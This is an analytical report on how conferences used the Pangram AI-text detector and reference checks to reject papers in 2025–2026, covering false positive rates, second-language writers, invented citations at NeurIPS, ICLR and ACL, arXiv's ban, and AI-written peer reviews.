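Pangram is a neural network trained on examples of human and AI writing. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), which compared several detectors with human readers, lists "hard negative mining" as part of the training. In this step, the developers find human texts that the network mistakes for AI writing and train it further on those, which should reduce false alarms. The company keeps the network private, so outsiders can test it only by submitting text.

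When NeurIPS announced its rejections, it described how Pangram scores a paper. Pangram estimates the probability that each window of about 250 to 350 words contains AI-generated text, and flags the window if that probability is above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged.

A 6,000-word paper has about 20 windows, so it scores 90% if Pangram flags 18 of them. A window with a probability of 0.76 counts as much as one with 0.99, while one with 0.74 isn't counted.

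A paper that scores 100% may still contain human sentences, because a window can mix human and AI writing. A score of 100% also does not prove that the authors broke a rule, because the score is the share of the text flagged as AI-written, not the probability of guilt.

Smaller windows show more precisely where the AI text is, but they give the classifier less to go on. The chairs of NeurIPS's position paper track measured this loss on ten position papers that they had ChatGPT generate:

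| Window size | Average score | Papers scoring 50% or more | 70% or more | 90% or more | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 words | 61.8% | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | none | none |
| About 100 words | 91% | all | all | 7 of 10 | none |
| 250 to 350 words | 100% | all | all | all | all |

The chairs settled on windows of about 100 words. At that size, a paper written entirely by ChatGPT scores only about 91%, so a submission that reaches 90% looks roughly like a fully machine-written paper.

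### The NeurIPS position paper track

For the 2026 position paper track, NeurIPS (2026) put more weight on how well authors argued their position and supported it with evidence. The track's chairs, Alex Lu, Seth Lazar and David Rugamer, also required that people substantially write the final paper. Authors could use AI in the research, but in the text only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". They had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. A breach could lead to desk rejection, but the rule did not mention a detector.

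The chairs reasoned that AI-generated text is often slick but can differ from what the authors meant, so reviewers have to check it. Even when the text is sound, it can be unclear who deserves credit for the ideas.

When the chairs first ran Pangram, 273 of 969 submissions scored 100%. They found this surprisingly high and tested which kinds of AI use would trigger the detector. They chose ten FAccT papers from 2022 that resembled position papers, took one random 100-word passage from each, and had GPT-5.5 work on the passages in 12 ways:

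- **Clearly permissible:** proofreading and light copy-editing.
- **Borderline:** heavy copy-editing, reorganising an argument's presentation, several rounds of alternating human and AI edits, and translation.
- **Clearly impermissible:** writing a passage from a one-sentence plan, rewriting that changed the claims or reasoning, writing an original passage, and writing a passage to which a person then made minor edits.
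- **Diagnostic:** inserting leftover chatbot phrases, and completing between 5% and 95% of a passage.

Pangram flagged none of the permissible uses, and it did flag the clearly impermissible ones. It never flagged a passage in which the model had written 20% or less. The chairs took this as a sign that papers with very high scores had broken the rule, and set these thresholds:

| Decision | Pangram score | Further condition | Papers |
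|---|---|---|---|
| Desk rejection | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Desk rejection | 80% or more | An author had several single-author submissions, at least one of them above this threshold, or an author had another desk rejection | 79 |
| Desk rejection | 50% or more | The authors declared that they had not used AI, or declared nothing | 22 |
| Request for evidence | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

The chairs therefore rejected 178 papers (18.4%) outright, normally without appeal, and asked authors for evidence in another 123 cases (12.7%). About 123 papers scored 90% or more at the 100-word setting, so the 77 in the first row can't be all of them. The chairs presumably counted the rest under the second rule.

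Authors in the last row had until June 15 to supply an online version of the paper with its editing history. They had to identify a draft from before the AI edits, one from just after the heaviest AI edits, and the final text. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its work. The chairs would consider equivalent evidence.

NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many authors appealed or how many appeals succeeded. Its June newsletter summary of the case gives only the original totals (NeurIPS, 2026). The appeals would have been useful evidence about the detector, because they are the only cases in which the chairs could compare a score with a record of how the paper was written.

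### How many of the rejected authors could be innocent?

If all 969 submissions were innocent, a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about one of them, and a rate of 5% would flag about 48. The chairs rejected 178, so false positives could explain every rejection only if the rate were about 18%.

This also lets us put an upper limit on the expected number of mistakes without guessing how many authors cheated. At a false positive rate of 1%, we would expect at most about ten of the 178 rejections to be false alarms. At 5%, we would expect at most 48, or 27% of the rejections, which would be a serious injustice even though most of the decisions were right.

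The chance that a particular flagged paper is guilty depends on how common the violation is. If a share *π* of papers break the rule, and the detector flags a share *t* of those and a share *f* of the innocent ones, then

$$P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{t\pi}{t\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

For example, suppose 200 of the 969 papers broke the rule, and the detector catches 70% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It would flag 140 papers that broke the rule and about eight that didn't, so about 95% of the flagged papers would have broken the rule.

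The same detector can be much less fair at a venue where few people break the rule. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) considers a conference with 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of violations with a 1% false positive rate. If 5% of authors broke the rule, the detector would flag 800 of them and 190 innocent authors. If only 1% did, it would flag 160 guilty authors and 198 innocent ones. A detector that works tolerably for position papers could therefore accuse mostly innocent people in a track with fewer violations.

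Pangram's false positive rate on text written without AI seems to be very low. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports the most relevant test, which used version 3.3.2, the version NeurIPS used. Of 5,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, Pangram flagged one, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.11%.

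Other tests also found that Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor its competitor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts. Jabarian and Imas compared commercial detectors in 2025 and found that only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy, according to a summary in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026). Pangram reports that its detector mistook no fully human ICLR reviews from 2022 for fully AI-generated ones.

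### The dispute over the NeurIPS rejections

None of these tests measured the error rate among the authors NeurIPS judged. The chairs cited audits with false positive rates below 0.1%, and none of the 159 FAccT papers they used as a control scored 50% or higher. But zero out of 159 is compatible with a true rate of almost 2%, and those papers were from 2022. People who now read AI text every day may have picked up some of its habits, which would make what they write themselves in 2026 look more machine-written than human writing from 2018.

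Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram 3.2 on 642 published abstracts. It flagged none of those from 2013 to 2015, but 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. Undisclosed AI use probably explains most of the increase, but nobody can check whether it explains all of it without knowing how the recent abstracts were written.

Judging whole papers made the chairs less likely to flag a human-written one by mistake. If Pangram's errors fell on windows at random, a human-written paper would almost never have 90% of its windows flagged. However, an author's style runs through the whole paper, so a detector that misclassifies one window is more likely to misclassify the next.

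#### Polished papers

A greater worry is that a detector may flag a paper that its author wrote and then had a model polish. The detector may be correct that a model produced some of the wording, but the NeurIPS rule allowed copy-editing, so the author would not have broken it.

Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract to improve the prose and make it sound more human, without showing it the rest of the paper. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013 to 2015, although it had flagged none of the originals. It flagged 80% of the rewritten recent abstracts.

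Differences between the tests may explain why these numbers seem to contradict the chairs' finding that Pangram flagged no permissible uses. Karr and colleagues asked the model for a rewrite and did not limit it to grammar, so their results are closest to the chairs' borderline category of heavy copy-editing. Their abstracts were also longer than the chairs' 100-word passages, which gave Pangram more text to analyse. The chairs tried each use on only ten passages, so even if Pangram flagged none of the ten, the true flagging rate for that use could be as high as about 26%.

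An author who asks a model to "improve the writing" of every paragraph might sincerely call that copy-editing. If Pangram flagged 80% of such a paper's windows, as it flagged 80% of the recent abstracts, the paper would score about 80%, which is where the chairs started asking for evidence. Papers that score above 90% are less likely to belong to such authors, but some could.

The chairs acknowledged that authors who use AI extensively but responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who break the rule. They said they had set conservative thresholds to limit false positives, because norms on AI use are still emerging and terms such as "copy-editing" are ambiguous. They thought that the burden of drawing finer distinctions should not fall on the research community, and that authors who rely heavily on AI should document their process. That seems a reasonable request for future years,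 but it was hard on authors in 2026, who learned only after submitting what kind of documentation they would need.

#### Declarations and related papers

Another objection is that the chairs treated an author's declaration as evidence against them. The chairs rejected a paper with a score between 50% and 80% if its authors had declared no AI use, but not if they had declared some.

It made some sense to reject papers at a lower score when their authors denied using AI. AI copy-editing could innocently explain a moderately high score, and these authors had ruled that explanation out. Their denial is false if Pangram is right about the text, but an honest author whose paper was wrongly flagged would make the same denial. The declaration therefore can't protect against the detector's mistakes, and authors who truthfully said they had used no AI could be rejected at a lower score than those who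 admitted to copy-editing with it.

The condition about related papers has a similar weakness. The chairs treated an author's other rejected submissions, or several single-author ones, as grounds for extra scrutiny. Someone with many solo papers is more likely to have had a model write them. But two high scores for the same author are not independent evidence if the detector misreads that author's style. Co-authors could also lose a paper, and the chance to appeal, because of a colleague's other submission.

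Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that a detector result should never be enough on its own to justify the most serious penalty. They propose a series of steps, each requiring stronger evidence, that starts with a request for clarification and leads to a sanction only after people have investigated. They also want a venue to decide, before it sees any cases, what rate of false accusations it will tolerate. The NeurIPS chairs chose their window size after scoring the submissions once, though the change reduced the number of papers with very high scores.

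Under that proposal, the chairs could not have rejected the 77 papers in the first row on the score alone. Giving those authors the same chance to submit drafts as the other 123 would have meant more reading for the chairs, but would have protected the people whom a mistake would harm most.

#### The chairs' own papers

One rejected author reported that Pangram also gave high scores to the chairs' own papers. Those scores could be correct, since the chairs may have used AI on those papers. Doing so would not necessarily have been inconsistent, because the track's rule may not have applied to those papers and the chairs' announcement says that careful use of AI can benefit research.

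If the papers had been written without AI, the scores would be false positives, which would matter a great deal. High scores on papers from before ChatGPT would settle the question in the author's favour. The announcement came out with the decisions and does not discuss the complaint.

### What detectors miss

A detector's ability to catch AI text depends heavily on which model wrote it. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce human-written abstracts to their key points and then write new abstracts from those. The detector Pangram classified 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, compared with 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model with downloadable weights. They did not test Anthropic's Claude models.

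To find out why, they trained their own detectors, each set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. A detector trained on GPT-4's rewrites caught only 0.2% of GPT-5.4's, and detectors trained on the newest OpenAI models caught almost none of GPT-4's. How well a detector trained on one model worked on another depended on whether the two models favoured similar words, even when both came from the same company.

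Training on every model did not fully solve the problem:

| How they combined the 23 models | Human abstracts wrongly flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| One detector per model, flagging a paper if any detector did | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| One detector trained on rewrites from all the models | 0.8% | 33.8% |

Together, the 23 detectors caught nearly all the AI text, but because they made different mistakes, they also wrongly flagged one in eight human abstracts. The single detector avoided most of those false alarms but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Pangram's results resemble the second row, with fewer false alarms and more misses.

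A conference therefore has to retest its detector whenever a widely used model comes out or the detector changes. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on September 30, 2026, so the measurements of that version may not apply to the one conferences use next.

Adding a second detector might not help much. Requiring both to agree would protect some innocent authors, but it would also clear many guilty ones. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared an earlier version of Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles. Of the 500 articles that Pangram flagged as AI, GPTZero classed 108 as human. It flagged only 10 of the 500 that Pangram had passed. Nobody checked which detector was right, but GPTZero probably missed some AI text, since in Karr and colleagues' tests it missed about 40% of the AI-rewritten abstracts, compared with 13% to 19% for Pangram.

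Authors can also disguise AI text. Karr and colleagues put their AI-rewritten abstracts through Undetectable AI, a commercial "humanizer" that rewords text to evade detectors. Pangram then missed more than 96% of them. The researchers did not check whether the disguised abstracts still made scientific sense, so a careful author might have to correct the result. Even so, an unscrupulous author could probably have avoided a NeurIPS rejection with little effort. Those most at risk were people who thought they had nothing to hide and rule-breakers who did not bother to disguise their text.

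A conference might try to catch more AI-written text by also counting text that Pangram labels as mixed or AI-assisted, but this would produce more false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT. Both detectors rarely labelled an essay AI-written, but their false positive rates were much higher when "mixed" labels also counted.

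### Researchers who write in a second language

Early detectors were biased against people writing in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test of seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly classified more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren.

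Many of those detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Models tend to write predictable text, but so do people with a limited vocabulary. Having ChatGPT enrich the word choice of the TOEFL essays made detectors less likely to flag them. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found an exception in Czech, where essays by non-native speakers were on average less predictable than those by native speakers.

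The choice of detector matters a great deal for academic papers too. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an English editing service. On the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rate was 0% for Binoculars, 25% for Fast-DetectGPT, 88% for RADAR and 100% for the simplest method. One of the researchers works for the editing service.

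Their data also included each manuscript after a professional editor had improved the English. The editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32% but lowered that of another detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. Both versions had the same ideas and authors, so the detectors were reacting to the style.

Binoculars looks fair in this test but is not much use for screening. Nakajima and Mizuno found that it missed more than two-thirds of the AI rewrites from every model they tried. Pangram clearly misses fewer, but Park and colleagues did not test it. The PNAS abstracts on which Pangram did well had been through a journal's editorial process, so they are poor evidence of how it classifies hurried conference submissions in imperfect English.

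With Pangram, the larger risk for these researchers probably comes from legitimate language help. Someone might write a paper in Chinese and have a model translate it, so the model writes all the English text but contributes none of the ideas. The NeurIPS chairs considered translation a borderline use. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope. The documentation also excludes reference sections and warns of errors when software extracts text from a PDF, the format in which conferences receive papers.

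### What the score measures

A detector suited NeurIPS's position paper track unusually well because the track's rule was about who wrote the prose. The chairs also argued that recognisably AI-written prose is itself a drawback, since readers can't tell whether anyone checked it. On that view, a paper's style matters even if all its ideas came from the authors.

Most rules depend less on a paper's wording. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia note that the main NeurIPS track does not require authors to mention routine language editing, while ICLR does. A paper that leaves out this disclosure could therefore break the rules at ICLR but be acceptable at NeurIPS, even though its detector score is the same. A detector can't tell whether the authors disclosed their use of AI.

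The scores also vary with the kind of prose. Karr and colleagues found that scores tended to rise with the share of long words and academic vocabulary and fall with the share of numbers and symbols. Pangram flagged 70% of the recent Gemini-polished abstracts in computer science and 86% of those in political science. Position papers consist mostly of argument, so they may score higher than technical papers written with as much AI help. A threshold that works for one track could be too strict or too lenient for another.

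A high detector score can be a good reason for a chair to read a paper early or ask its authors for drafts, but it is only indirect evidence about the quality of the research. The score would barely change if someone corrected a false step in a proof or replaced an invented table of results with real ones. A paper that restates someone else's method under a new name may score no higher than an original paper written in the same style.

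## What do invented references reveal?

An invented reference cites a work that doesn't exist, so whoever added it can't have read it. Anyone can confirm this by searching for the title, whereas an AI-text detector only estimates a probability from the wording. Conferences have therefore been more willing to reject papers over invented references than over detector scores. But the authors may have been more careful with the rest of the paper than with the bibliography.

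### Why language models invent references

References follow a rigid pattern of names, title, venue and year, which a model that predicts likely words can easily learn. The details of a particular paper are much harder to reproduce, especially if the paper appeared only a few times in the training data. A model that hasn't learned those details can still fill in the pattern with common surnames, fashionable keywords and a well-known conference.

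GPTZero, which sells an AI-text detector and a reference checker, published 100 examples of invented references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists one reference that combines the title of one real paper with the authors, year and conference of another. Other errors are much easier to spot, such as a reference credited to "Firstname Lastname and Others" and one with an arXiv number ending in XXXX.

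The company distinguishes such references from ordinary mistakes, as in this example:

| | Authors | Title | Published in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning | *Nature*, 2015 |
| Flawed | The same three, with some names shortened | Deep leaning | *Nature*, 2015 |
| Invented | Samuel LeCun Jackson | Deep learning | *Science & Nature*, 2021 |

People have always made errors like the one in the second row. The third is hard to explain as a typing mistake.

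However, an author can cite a nonexistent paper without using a language model. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found that Google Scholar listed a 2024 ACL paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" that ACL never published. Someone who copied that entry, or whose reference manager imported it, would have an invented reference in a paper they wrote themselves. They would still have cited a paper they hadn't read, which is careless but common.

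GPTZero's results also suggest that invented references and AI-written prose often occur separately. The company's AI-text detector marked two of the 51 papers in its list as likely AI-generated and 20 as a likely mix of human and AI text, and left the other 29 unmarked. The detector may have missed some AI text, but many authors probably wrote most of their paper themselves and used a model for the related work or the bibliography.

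### How ICLR checked its submissions

ICLR's rules for 2026 made authors responsible for anything a language model contributed, and treated invented references as a breach of its code of ethics. The chairs also ran AI-text detectors, but said they would act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence of a violation. They described the check on references in ICLR's retrospective:

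1. **Extract.** Software pulled the reference list out of each submission.
2. **Search.** The software looked for each reference in several bibliographic databases and on the web, and flagged those it could not match.
3. **First human check.** Area chairs examined the flagged references.
4. **Second human check.** The program chairs examined all the flagged references again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper.
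5. **Reject and hear appeals.** The chairs desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference, and authors could appeal.

The human checks were necessary because the software often flagged real papers. For example, if authors cited a Chinese paper and translated its title into English, a search for the English title might find nothing.

Sakai and colleagues' study shows how such errors arise. They compared the titles in reference lists with titles in databases, using the formula

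$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{d}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, and |*s*₁| and |*s*₂| are the titles' lengths. They flagged a reference if no title in the databases reached 0.9. "Deep leaning" differs from "Deep learning" by one character in 13, so it scores 0.92 and passes. But Semantic Scholar had cut a real title, "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural language generation tasks", off after the word "natural". The shortened title is 26 characters shorter than the full 86, so it scores only 0.70, and an author who copied it would be flagged for citing a real paper.

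They applied this method to 17,842 papers from ACL and two related conferences, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. It flagged 2,950 papers, and the researchers checked all of them by hand. Only 295, or one in ten, contained an invented reference. The more flagged references a paper had, the more likely it was to contain an invented one:

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Share with a confirmed invented reference |
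|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 77% |

Checking only papers with four or more flags would save a conference a lot of work, but it would miss 236 of the 295 guilty papers. ICLR's web search should have cleared some of the false alarms before anyone had to look at them.

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) built a reference checker that cost about four cents per paper when they ran it on a whole venue. At that price, checking all 19,525 ICLR 2026 submissions would cost about $780.

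ICLR's retrospective does not break down its 779 desk rejections by cause. The chairs wrote only that the reference check partly explained the high number, so the check led to the rejection of at most 4% of submissions. Knowing how many authors appealed successfully would show whether three human checks were enough.

### Accepted papers with invented references

ACL's 2026 program chairs found invented references much later in the process, after reviewers had already spotted many during ACL Rolling Review and those papers had been excluded. The chairs used an automated tool called WisPaper to check the final versions of accepted papers, which no longer had to be anonymous. Program chairs and senior area chairs then confirmed by hand that the flagged references did not exist.

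Over 100 accepted papers had at least one invented reference. The chairs rejected all of them, even though some authors might already have made travel plans. In their ACL statement, the chairs called fabricating a citation "a serious breach of ethics" and said that letting an automated system do so was equally unacceptable.

After a meeting with the ACL executive, the chairs updated the statement to add that the affected papers would have to "go through the normal resubmission process". The executive therefore did not reverse the rejections. The chairs did not explain what other arrangement they had considered.

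Resubmission is an inefficient way to correct a bibliography. If each of 100 papers needed three new reviews, reviewers would spend 600 to 1,500 hours on work that their colleagues had already judged worth publishing. In ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2026), the chairs recommend that future conferences check references at submission as well as before publication. An early check would have saved time for both the authors and the first reviewers.

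GPTZero, an outside company, found a similar problem at NeurIPS after the 2025 conference. It scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and published 100 confirmed examples in January 2026. The examples come from 51 papers, although the report says 53 in one place. GPTZero has a commercial interest in making the problem look serious, and its report ends by recommending its own checker. But it printed each reference with an explanation of what was wrong, so readers can check the examples themselves.

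One listed paper included an invented reference that had the right lead author but the wrong title, the wrong arXiv number and mostly wrong co-authors. Its authors replied that a mistake had occurred when they generated the reference, and supplied the correct one. The invented reference had replaced a real source, whose authors would have lost credit if nobody had noticed.

The NeurIPS board told Goldman, who reported the findings in Fortune, that such errors need not invalidate a paper. It also said it was monitoring how researchers use language models. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a sarcastically titled post on a statistics blog, took the response as a sign that the board was unsure what to do. According to Shmatko and colleagues, NeurIPS's policy already allowed it to reject a paper or revoke its acceptance over invented references.

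The different checks give these rates:

| Published or accepted papers | Papers checked | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 7,236 | 20 (0.3%) |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 10,606 | 275 (2.6%) |
| NeurIPS 2025, GPTZero's list | 4,841 | 51 (1.1%) |
| ACL 2026 | About 4,500 | Over 100 (about 2%) |

These figures are mostly lower bounds. Sakai and colleagues looked mainly at references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL venue, and GPTZero says it found hundreds of invented references but listed only 100. Russinovich and colleagues estimate that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers has at least two likely invented references, a much higher share than in GPTZero's list. However, they also count references to real papers as invented if the author list is substantially wrong, and some of the references they flag may be false alarms. The true share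 for NeurIPS is probably between 1% and 5%, depending partly on how wrong a reference must be to count as invented.

### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked model output. His reasoning goes further than the NeurIPS board's. According to 404 Media, he argued that if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that authors did not check what a model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". FlowingData (2026) quotes him explaining that authors may still use language models, but each is responsible for the whole paper.

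Besides invented references, the evidence can include comments that a chatbot left in the text. One of Dietterich's examples is a note that the numbers in a table are illustrative and that the author should replace them with real ones. Such a note would be far more damaging than a false citation, because it casts doubt on the results.

According to TechSpot, moderators must verify the evidence before arXiv imposes a ban, and authors can appeal before it becomes final. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that an author can ask for reinstatement after the one-year ban. In some cases, he said, arXiv will then accept only work that has passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference, and it typically lifts this restriction after three such papers.

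arXiv usually holds all the co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. It makes an exception for collaborations with thousands of members, which it expects to identify and punish the person at fault. This is sensible for a large physics experiment, but a co-author on a five-person paper may have had just as little to do with the bibliography.

There is little public evidence of how often arXiv has imposed the ban. 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet summarising a *Nature* report, states that arXiv banned a group of authors in May over invented references. It gives no number or names, and may be referring only to the announcement of the rule.

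Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). arXiv has nearly 300 volunteer moderators, who handle about 1,000 papers a day with help from a detection algorithm. Readers can report papers that get through. Sigurðsson says the hard part is testing and deploying new tools, because they soon become outdated as models improve and users adapt.

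### How much should one bad reference count?

Invented references would be a good reason to distrust a paper's results if careless citation usually accompanied careless research. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by trying to reproduce experiments from papers with and without invented references. Russinovich and colleagues found likely invented references even in award-winning papers, so the fault can evidently occur in work that experts admire. msukhareva, who investigated the serial workshop submitter, thinks the rejected ACL papers were original, high-quality work that had taken months, but she still supports strict enforcement.

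Sakai and colleagues provide weak evidence that papers with suspicious references did worse in review. Their software flagged references in 30% of the public submissions from ACL Rolling Review's February 2025 cycle, but in only 18% of the papers published at ACL 2025, the conference linked to that cycle. The evidence is weak because most flags were false alarms, only about one in six submissions was public, and some authors may have corrected their references before publication.

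In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis questions how much references matter. He argues that a long bibliography was often mainly a hard-to-produce signal that the author had studied the literature. He also quotes a colleague who compared invented references to typos that leave a paper's conclusions unchanged. The comparison is fair for the fifth citation in a list showing that a topic is popular, but not when a proof relies on a theorem from a paper that doesn't exist, or when authors take a baseline result from one. A reviewer who finds an invented reference should therefore check what the authors used it for.

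The number of invented references in a paper is also evidence of how they got there. GPTZero listed one in each of 22 papers, two in each of 25, and 13 in a single paper. A careless import could explain one or two, but 13 suggest that a model wrote much of the bibliography and nobody checked it.

Most venues do not make this distinction. Reiter (2026) explains in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* that ACL Rolling Review now desk-rejects any paper with an invented reference and may also reject the authors' other submissions. He supports the rule because he considers fabricated citations a violation of research integrity. EMNLP 2026 went further and hired GPTZero to check every bibliography. A single unverifiable reference could lead to rejection and make all the authors ineligible to submit to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027.

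A penalty for every author falls hardest on people with many co-authors. Suppose a professor co-authors ten papers a year, and each independently has the 2.6% chance found for ACL's conferences in 2025. The chance that at least one contains an invented reference is

$$1-(1-0.026)^{10}\approx 23\%.$$

The professor and blameless co-authors could then lose two years of submissions because a student or intern added one bad citation. msukhareva notes that teams often leave the search for related work to their most junior members. It is reasonable to expect senior authors to run a four-cent check before submitting, but a two-year ban for skipping it once seems excessive.

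Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties. They would give authors a checking tool before submission, ask for corrections when a paper has only a few invented references, and make sure the published version includes them. This would do more than bans to keep false references out of the literature. But it would make reference checks much less useful for finding unchecked papers, because someone who had a model write the whole paper could clean up the bibliography with the same tool. Conferences have to decide whether they care more about correcting references or finding unchecked papers. Since a determined cheat can already buy a checker, conferences would probably lose little by offering one to everybody.

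Even now, checking for invented references catches only careless users of AI. It can't find an invented experiment, or a copied method whose source is missing from the bibliography. A reference list with no invented entries is therefore not evidence that anyone checked the rest of the paper.

### Are invented references becoming rarer?

Better tools should reduce the problem. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind, and concluded that these tools almost never invent sources. They retrieve real papers first, and ordinary code, rather than the model, verifies each citation. The remaining errors are wrong details copied from a database and, more seriously, real papers cited for claims they do not support. Software that only checks whether a reference exists would miss the second kind.

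Search can also return invented papers that have got into databases. Sakai and colleagues warn that AI systems that collect citations automatically could spread these entries further. More than one publication already cites the nonexistent paper on attack prompts.

Published papers do not yet show a decline in invented references. At ACL's conferences, the share of papers with invented references rose about ninefold between 2024 and 2025. It was highest at EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, at 3.7%. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education, found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's SIGCSE conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. The researchers still consider them rare.

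ACL 2026's rate of about 2% was below the 3.3% that Sakai and colleagues found among comparable papers at EMNLP 2025, but about twice the 1% they found at ACL 2025. ACL's reviewers had also already removed some offending papers in 2026, so the 2% isn't clear evidence of an improvement. The chairs used a different tool, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

Papers published in early 2026 were mostly written in 2025, so they are poor evidence about current models. The number of invented references also depends on how many authors have a model write their bibliography. If three times as many did so while models invented references half as often, the number would still rise by 50%. The best test would be to run the same checker on one conference's submissions every year, before any screening. ICLR is well placed to do this because most of its submissions are public.

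## Do AI-written papers and reviews make decisions worse?

A conference could accept weak AI-generated papers, give good papers less attention, or lose human judgement when overloaded reviewers have a model write their reviews. There is strong evidence that many reviewers use a model for part of the job, and fairly strong evidence that the resulting reviews are too generous to weak papers. Whether many weak papers get in as a result is much less clear, because heavily AI-written submissions still tend to get low scores. Good papers seem to be faring worse at ICLR, but nobody has shown how much of that is due to AI.

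### How AI-written papers fare

The chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, who had struggled to work out what many abstracts claimed, also measured how AI-written papers did in review. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee ran the submissions and reviews from the workshop's three editions through Pangram, using the same version and thresholds as the NeurIPS position paper track.

Submissions rose from 143 at ICML 2024 to 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026. Single-author papers rose from 9% to 24% of the total, or from about 13 to roughly 200, and this increase accounts for more than a quarter of the growth. The share from people who were first author on more than one submission rose from 6% to 19%. Both groups of papers contained more AI-written text than average.

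The best papers were still mostly human-written. Pangram flagged less than a quarter of the text as AI-generated in over 90% of the spotlights, the workshop's top tier. Lower tiers had more flagged text, and rejected and desk-rejected papers had the most. Heavily AI-written papers also had a much lower acceptance rate than human-written ones.

The chairs caused part of this pattern by using Pangram scores for abstracts to pick candidates for desk rejection. But they desk-rejected only 59 papers, and reviewers and area chairs judged the rest. Reviewers may have marked down sound research because the prose seemed AI-written, and inexperienced authors may write weaker papers with or without AI. The pattern shows that few AI-heavy papers reached the top, but not that AI made anyone's research worse.

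A weak paper that got into this workshop also did little harm to the others. The workshop had about 200 places for posters at the venue, and it accepted other papers that met its standard as virtual posters. A weak paper could take a better one's place in the room, but the better paper would still be accepted. At a conference that accepts a roughly fixed share of papers, a weak paper can keep a better one from being accepted at all.

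AI-heavy papers also score badly at the large conferences. Emi found that ICLR 2026 submissions with more AI text had lower average review scores. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text from ICLR 2024 and 2025 came from a model, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. Human reviewers gave the AI-assisted papers an average of 4.15 out of 10 and the others 5.12.

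Low scores keep most such papers out. The NeurIPS chairs' figure of 1% for AI-generated papers at ICLR 2026 is consistent with this, if it refers to accepted papers. However, the number accepted also depends on how many are submitted. A conference that accepts 5% of its AI-generated papers would publish 25 if it received 500, and 400 if it received 8,000. We can't tell from these studies how many weak papers were accepted, because none of them checked whether the accepted AI-heavy papers were correct or original.

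### Kinder reviews for weak papers

AI-written text became more common in the workshop's reviews as well as its papers. In 2024, almost every review read as human-written. By 2026, Pangram flagged at least one passage as AI-written in half of the reviews and the whole text in 17%.

Arditi and colleagues found 24 heavily AI-written papers with at least one clearly AI-written review and at least one clearly human-written one. On these papers, scores in the AI-written reviews were 1.38 points higher on average, and all four component ratings were also more favourable. The gap was smaller when the comparison wasn't limited to papers with both kinds of review. AI-written reviews of heavily AI-written papers then averaged 3.82, and human-written ones 3.08.

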